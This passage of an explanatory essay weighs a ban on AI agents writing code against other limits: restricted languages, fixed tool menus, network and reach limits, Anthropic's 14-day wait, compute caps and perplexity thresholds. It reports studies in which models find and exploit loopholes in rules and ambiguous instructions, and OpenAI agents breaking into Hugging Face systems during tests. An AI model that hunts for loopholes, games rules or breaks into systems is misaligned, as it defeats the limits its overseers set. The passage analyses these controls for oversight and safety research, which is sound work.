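Some jobs also need far too many steps for an agent to do one by one. Levine and colleagues' model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training it took about 2 × 10²² operations. An agent that performed one operation per tool call, at a hundred calls a second, would need more than six trillion years.

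A ban on code could stop an agent from training a model if its computer had no training software and it couldn't get the software from someone else. If the software is already there, the agent can start a training run with one tool call, and the run is fast because it uses code that people wrote earlier. AI companies, where self-improvement would be most likely to begin, have plenty of training software.

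### Programs that run without the model

The same differences in speed and reliability are the best argument for a ban. A model that acts only through tool calls has to be running at every step. Its operators can count the steps, slow them down, check each one before it happens, or end the activity by switching off the model. They can't control a program in these ways by controlling the model that wrote it, because the program can still run after the model has stopped, and it may take millions of steps a second without anyone approving them.

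Programs are also very easy to copy. The archive script has about 200 characters, so a million copies would take up about 200 megabytes. Each copy could run every night on a different computer at almost no cost. For a million agents to do the same job from the English sentence, somebody would have to pay for at least a million passes through a model every night, and the supply of chips limits the number of passes. Any harmful line in the script would also be in every copy.

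Programs can also build on one another. An agent allowed to write code can make a tool and later use it to make a better one. If the agent is banned from writing code, it can still keep notes on what worked, but a model has to read and follow them each time.

A supporter of the ban can therefore accept that tool calls and English sentences are executable and still prefer them to code. On this view, the ban can have loopholes and still be useful if it shifts most of an agent's work from programs to individual actions, because a monitor can see those actions and they happen slowly enough for people to intervene.

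This is a serious argument, but it supports drawing the line somewhere else. A ban based on a list of programming languages would allow the storage rule, which also keeps running without the model. It would forbid an `mv` command that moves one report, although that command doesn't persist or spread. The ban would also make oversight harder, because an inspector can read a script in advance but not a series of tool calls.

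### Vague borders and agents that search for them

The table has several unclear cells, but so would a table for almost any useful rule. Drivers know they need headlights at midnight, even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. The appeals court in the New Jersey case upheld a criminal law despite difficult borderline cases. Agents write much of their code in a few popular languages, so even a loosely worded ban would cover a great deal of it.

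That reply works for headlights because traffic law doesn't affect when the sun sets. An agent trained to get results may respond to the rule, because it searches for whatever works best among the outputs it is allowed to produce. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, describes the general problem. If designers forbid the action that a system rates highest, the system may next choose the most similar action that the ban doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned action probably served the system's goal well. A similar action may serve it nearly as well and be just as dangerous.

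According to the first article, the problem should be expected only when a system chooses actions for their results, its designers cannot specify exactly which results they value, and there are too many similar actions for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer can forbid the centre square and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Nobody can do that for program text, because the close substitutes for a banned Python script include the same script in an unlisted language, a shell command, a spreadsheet formula and a detailed description in English.

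In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how such a search deals with human rules. They took 32 real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed, removed the amendments, and built a simulation around each regulation. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second model worked out what the plan would achieve and scored it. Training made high-scoring plans more likely. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the software added a rule against it and the training continued.

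The model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the real amendments. Without further training, the same model found only 43%, although it also received a growing list of rules. In the airline ticket simulation, a single plan exploited loopholes that matched nine of the ten amendments. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on the total found.

Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds. Later plans often used the same trick as before, in language closer to that of the new rules. The researchers explain that many of the new rules banned the visible form of a trick but not the mechanism behind it. A list of forbidden programming languages has the same weakness, because it restricts how an agent may write a procedure but not the procedure itself. The experiment used simulated institutions and fairly small models, so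 it shows how agents can get around such rules but not how often deployed agents would.

A model can also correctly identify what an instruction means and still exploit its wording. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with a user who asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away more than one, but was among the models that more readily exploited rules in which "and" and "or" were ambiguous. These models are now old, and the researchers had given them a goal that conflicted with the user's.

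Models don't always look for a way round a rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules, even unjust or absurd ones. It also distinguishes breaking the letter of a rule from breaking its spirit, and a ban on code would produce cases of both. For example, an agent that writes the archive script breaks the letter of the ban but does nothing its supporters fear, while one that asks an unrestricted model to program its successor may keep to the letter and still defeat the purpose.

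Vague rules also make agents inconsistent. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), some models used a two-step workaround that an ambiguous policy seemed to permit, while others refused, and both choices were defensible. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most cautious. Across repeated attempts, the variance in results was about 1.6 times as high on tasks with such loopholes as on other tasks. A vague ban on code could therefore forbid different things in practice depending on which model follows it.

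According to OpenAI, the agents that broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests in July 2026 acted through many kinds of output, from program code to plain-English messages.

Courts can tolerate vague laws partly because judges consider a person's intentions afterwards, and because people who fear punishment usually stay well away from anything that might be illegal. A filter that checks an agent's output has neither advantage. A second model could try to judge whether an output breaks the spirit of the ban. But in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, models asked to assess loopholes they had found themselves flagged only 37% as exploitative. The experiment didn't include an independent monitor, which might do better.

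### Taking the ability away

A developer could avoid having to decide which of an agent's outputs count as code by training a model that can't program, in line with Tegmark's rule. The developer would instead have to identify code in the training data, and accept that the model might lose other abilities too.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, measured what small models lose when they are trained without code. They trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, of which code made up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The model trained without code scored zero on programming tests, so in this case leaving out code did prevent the model from learning to program. Compared with that model, the one trained on 25% code was 3.4% better at reasoning in ordinary language and 3.4% worse at questions about the world. A model trained first on equal parts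 code and text, then mostly on text, beat a text-only model on both measures.

Other researchers also found that code improved reasoning, and *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the benefit as consistent across tasks, model sizes and designs. If that were right, a ban on the ability to generate code would make models worse at much more than programming. But in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they removed standalone programs from a collection of about 10 trillion tokens and replaced them with more of the other material. Programming scores fell sharply, but the model trained with the programs scored 14% lower on average in mathematics than the one trained without them. The difference was largest on hard problems and small on easy ones.

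The two studies' results differ partly because the studies define code differently. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup such as HTML and Markdown, while Zhao and colleagues counted only executable programs, without comments or explanations. Zhao's team kept pages that mix code with prose in both versions of their training data, and they suggest that this mixed material may account for some of the benefit in earlier studies. A developer might therefore be able to remove programs without harming a model's reasoning. But a model trained on pages full of code examples may still learn some programming, and also removing those pages could harm its reasoning.

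A filter for code may also remove text that nobody would call code. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from other text and applied it to mathematical writing. It selected long, indented, step-by-step derivations. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematics in the training data with these derivations raised the model's mathematics scores by nearly 18% on average and hardly changed its programming scores. Using the same classifier to remove code would remove these derivations too.

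Removing code from the training data could make a model worse at tool calls, a main alternative to writing programs. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on small language models, explains that a tool call consists largely of braces, quotation marks, colons and short names, which are common in code and rare in prose. Code also provides a huge number of examples of balanced brackets. Constrained decoding could ensure that the brackets are right, but the model would still have to decide when to call a tool. The developer could keep JSON files in the training data to help, but would then have to decide whether those files are code.

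Careful filtering still may not completely remove the ability to write code. Levine and colleagues tested models trained on text from before 1931, decades before Python existed. They gave the models a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem, and some of the answers were correct. One prompt included a function that shifts each letter forward five places in the alphabet, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that shifts them back. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example, and models trained on the modern web did far better. But the models trained on old text do improve, though slowly, as they get larger.

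A filter for code could also miss some programs. Levine and colleagues tried to exclude everything written after 1930 from their model's training data, but the model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Even if the filter caught every program, anyone who obtained the model's weights could later train the model on code.

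## Which limits on agents can be stated precisely?

A developer who filters code out of the training data has to decide what counts as code, but other limits don't require that decision. Whoever runs an agent can make it act in one particular language, keep its output from reaching other programs and machines, or rule out certain uses. Software can enforce the limits on language and reach, but no parser can check a limit on use, because it depends on what the work is for.

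### Languages kept weak on purpose

A ban on code specifies what an agent may not write. A harness can instead accept one language and reject everything else. Nobody then has to decide whether Python, YAML or English counts as code, because the harness won't run any of them.

Some languages suit this purpose because their designers deliberately left features out. Starlark, a cut-down relative of Python that Google developed for its build tool Bazel, has no `while` loops, its functions can't call themselves, and its `for` loops go through lists that can't grow during the loop, so every program finishes. Starlark programs also can't open files, contact other machines or read the clock unless the software that runs them supplies functions for doing so.

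Suppose a harness supplies two functions, `list_reports` and `move`. The agent can then write the archive task like this:

```python
def archive():
    for report in list_reports(older_than_days = 30):
        move(report, "archive/")

archive()
```

The interpreter parses the whole text and checks that every name in it refers to something before running anything. If the agent adds the line `delete(report)` to the loop, the interpreter finds no function called `delete` and rejects the program, so no reports move. Python would move the first report before stopping with an error. The original archive script fails on its first line because Starlark has no `import`.

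These checks can't show whether the program does what the user wanted. Starlark would accept `older_than_days = 0`, the same mistake the storage rule allowed. Dhall, a configuration language that has functions but no general recursion, is stricter because it checks the type of every value first. If a setting needs a natural number, Dhall rejects `"thirty"` and `-30` but accepts `0`.

Even if every program eventually finishes, some may take far too long. Ten nested loops of 1,000 rounds each make 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The harness therefore also needs a limit on the number of steps.

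Bitcoin's language, Script, is even weaker. Each payment carries a short script with the conditions for spending the money, such as a valid signature, and thousands of computers run the script to check that the conditions are met. No instruction can jump backwards, so a script can't take more steps than it has instructions, and its only result is yes or no. Ethereum, a later system, allows loops but charges for every step, and a program stops when its payment runs out. The payment sets an exact limit on computation without restricting what people can express.

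Linux uses a more elaborate check before it runs programs in its *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. Programmers submit small programs in an instruction set called eBPF, for example to discard unwanted network traffic. A *verifier* in the kernel follows the possible paths through each program without running it, and tracks the values that each variable could have. It rejects a program that reads the 24th byte of every incoming packet without first checking that the packet has at least 24 bytes, because with a shorter packet the program would read memory beyond the end of the packet.

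The verifier is consistent with Rice's theorem because it rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. For example, it rejects a program if its analysis hasn't finished after a million instructions. Programmers therefore sometimes have to rewrite a correct program until the verifier accepts it. The protection also depends on the verifier being correct, and researchers have found serious bugs in it.

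For an agent, the main drawback of a weak language is that it can't express some ordinary requests. An agent can't write "keep trying until the storage service responds" in Starlark, only something like "try up to 100 times". Somebody also has to write the functions that the harness supplies, and a careless choice of function can let code get around the language's limits. Bazel's build files, for example, are written in Starlark, but one of the rules they can use, `genrule`, takes a shell command as a string, which Bazel runs during the build.

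### A fixed menu of tools

An agent that can only make tool calls has an even weaker language, since each call is a single function with its arguments. If the harness accepts only the file names of the three reports from the June example and two destinations, there are six possible moves. A person can read all six in advance, although nobody can be sure which ones the model will choose.

The model can still repeat calls and choose between them, and Schuurmans showed that an agent with enough memory can carry out any computation in small steps. But whatever this agent computes, it can change the office's files only by moving three reports into one of two folders.

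Each narrow tool adds a few effects to what an agent can do, while a tool called `run_command` adds everything the agent's account is allowed to do. The schema for `move_file` then no longer limits where the agent can put a report, because the agent can use `mv` to move it to any folder the account can write to. Removing `move_file` would not prevent this either.

A general-purpose tool may not look like one. `write_file` is fairly harmless if it can only write to the reports folder, but if it can write anywhere, it can start programs by changing the scheduler's table. As with a list of permitted shell commands, somebody has to check which arguments can contain a program. For an argument that takes text, this may mean reading the tool's code.

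A fixed menu of tools becomes inconvenient when the job changes. If the office wants to compress its reports before archiving them, an agent with a shell can do so with one command, but with a fixed menu, a programmer must first add a tool. An office with many such requests will be tempted to add `run_command` rather than a new tool for each one.

### What an agent can reach

The operator can also leave the agent's language alone and remove interpreters. Four common limits work like this:

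| Limit | What software can enforce | What stays unclear | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shell | The agent's process can't start other programs | Whether a program that is already running, such as a spreadsheet, contains an interpreter | Compilers, tests and most command-line tools |
| No network | No data enters or leaves the machine | Whether an internal network counts | Current information and online services |
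| No other model to instruct | The agent can't contact any model service on a list | Which other services have a model inside them | Delegation and second opinions |
| A person reads first | Nothing runs until someone approves the exact text | Whether that person understood it | Speed |

A limit on an agent's use of other models has become harder to state precisely as ordinary services have added language models. A search engine that answers questions in full sentences is probably passing the agent's query to one, and many customer-service addresses probably do the same. The only sure way to enforce the limit may be to cut off the agent's network access.

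Tool calls take a long time to approve if a person must read everything before it runs. At ten seconds each, approving 3,000 calls to `move_file` takes more than eight hours. The same person could read the archive script in a few minutes, so an operator under this limit has a reason to prefer code.

OpenAI adopted a limit on reach in October 2026. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that after a series of incidents the company decided to stop letting its frontier (most advanced) models use the internet during training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran with no live internet access. A ban on live access is narrower than a ban on all internet content, because a training computer can still hold saved copies of web pages. A model can learn to read from these copies, but it can't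 practise on a site that changes or responds to its actions.

A rule about training doesn't automatically cover tests, and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic has temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Limits on reach also have broad support among researchers. In the Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities for AI safety and practices for managing agents. They want developers to confine agents to controlled environments to contain mistakes. Their ten principles for agents include *least privilege* (giving an agent only the access its task requires), human oversight and *interruptibility* (the ability to stop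 an agent while it is running). Tegmark is on the steering committee, but none of the ten principles forbids a kind of text.

Least privilege can be stated precisely if the task is precisely defined. The agent in the archive task needs to see the names and ages of the reports and move the reports to one folder, and it needs no network access. For an agent told to keep the office running smoothly, almost any access might prove necessary. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of their principles are harder to put into practice than others, especially in systems of several agents.

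Even for a simple task, the available controls may not match the limit an operator wants. Under ordinary Linux permissions, an account that can move a file out of a folder can also delete it, because both actions change the folder's list of contents. An operator who wants to allow moving but not deleting needs to give the agent a narrower tool, such as `move_file`, instead of direct access to the files.

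### Limits on use

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a voluntary first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. This limit restricts what the company does with a model, regardless of what the model writes.

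The promise's 14-day period is exact, but most of its other terms are not. Somebody has to decide when training ended, since developers save many versions of a model during training, and whether a model advances the frontier or only matches it. The phrase "aimed at" makes the promise depend on the researchers' purpose. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between such work and capabilities research.

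The wait burdens Anthropic fairly little, since researchers can carry on with the previous model, but its benefit is also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a takeoff in AI capabilities, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians of wide ranges.

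In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. The example given there allows for six more generations of Claude, which would mean only 12 weeks of waiting in total. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

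Some members of the US Congress want the government to be able to set such limits. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, November 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act, which has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft that followed. The draft would let CAISI, a federal agency that evaluates AI, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

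Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But the draft isn't law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Measuring growth and counting chips

A limit on how fast capabilities grow needs a unit of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its *log-perplexity* on a text of *N* tokens is

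*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured how well its models predicted a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of their training. Lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. At a score of around 0.76, models began to consistently solve mathematics problems that had long been open. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%.

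Companies could agree, for example, that nobody would go below a log-perplexity of 0.70 without first meeting a particular safety condition. That limit would be precise, but it might be on the wrong thing. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the measure covers only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them, because nearly all of that progress came from later stages. A limit on log-perplexity would have missed almost all of it.

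Computation is easier to count. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that prohibits training runs above a certain amount of computation. Levine and colleagues' model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, well below a limit of, say, 10²⁴. An inspector could establish this without reading any code or knowing what the model was for.

A limit on training computation goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years at those rates, a permitted training run could achieve what used to take 9 to 3,600 times as much computation. A government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would therefore probably need to restrict some research too.

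Barnett would like such restrictions to cover only research that increases general capabilities, but leaves their exact scope open. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a government could keep track of them and interview them about their work. Such monitoring would be far less effective once models could do the research themselves. Training such a model might take 10,000 chips or more, but running it might take only a few, and it could keep finding better methods without any large training run.

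Barnett thinks governments should act before models can automate AI research. But nobody knows how to measure whether a model has reached that point, so if a law banned models "able to automate AI research", inspectors couldn't tell which ones it covered.

Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a proposal from California's government, not yet law, that would let the state cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI systems do AI research. A company can count its chips and the hours they run, but it would still have to decide which of those hours went to AI research.

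### Is "AI research" easier to define than "code"?

In one respect, "AI research" is harder to define than "Python code", because a parser can recognize Python from the text alone, but the text of a training script doesn't show what the script is for.

Such a rule has a practical advantage, though, because it applies to companies, which can ask a regulator about a doubtful project before starting it. Companies also have budgets, project plans and records of who used which chips. A filter that inspects an agent's output usually has none of this information.

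Governments also define research for statistics and tax relief. The OECD's Frascati Manual, which many of them follow, requires the work to be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and possible to transfer or reproduce. These criteria would rightly exclude the archive task. But they might also exclude a company that trained a much more powerful model by following a known recipe with more chips, since the work may be neither novel nor very uncertain.

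Amodei recognizes the difficulty and, in a passage that Lifland quotes, describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are the mundane jobs that AI companies have used models for over the years, such as writing code to filter data or making the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. The waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere between them.

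Suppose that on the fifth day of the wait, an engineer asks Anthropic's new model to speed up a routine for multiplying matrices, because the company's safety tests are running late. The model makes the routine 10% faster. Training uses the same routine, so the next model will also train faster on the same chips. The promise allows the work if it is classified by its purpose, which was safety research, but if it is classified by its effect, it was capabilities research and the engineer should have waited. The change wouldn't affect compliance with a limit on the total number of operations, since the training run performs the same operations in less time.

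Anthropic could make its promise easier to check by barring everything the new model writes from the training software until the 15th day. The company's records of changes to that software would show whether it had complied. The rule would also delay harmless repairs by up to two weeks, and it would have to specify whether an engineer may read the model's explanation of the faster routine and write the code by hand.
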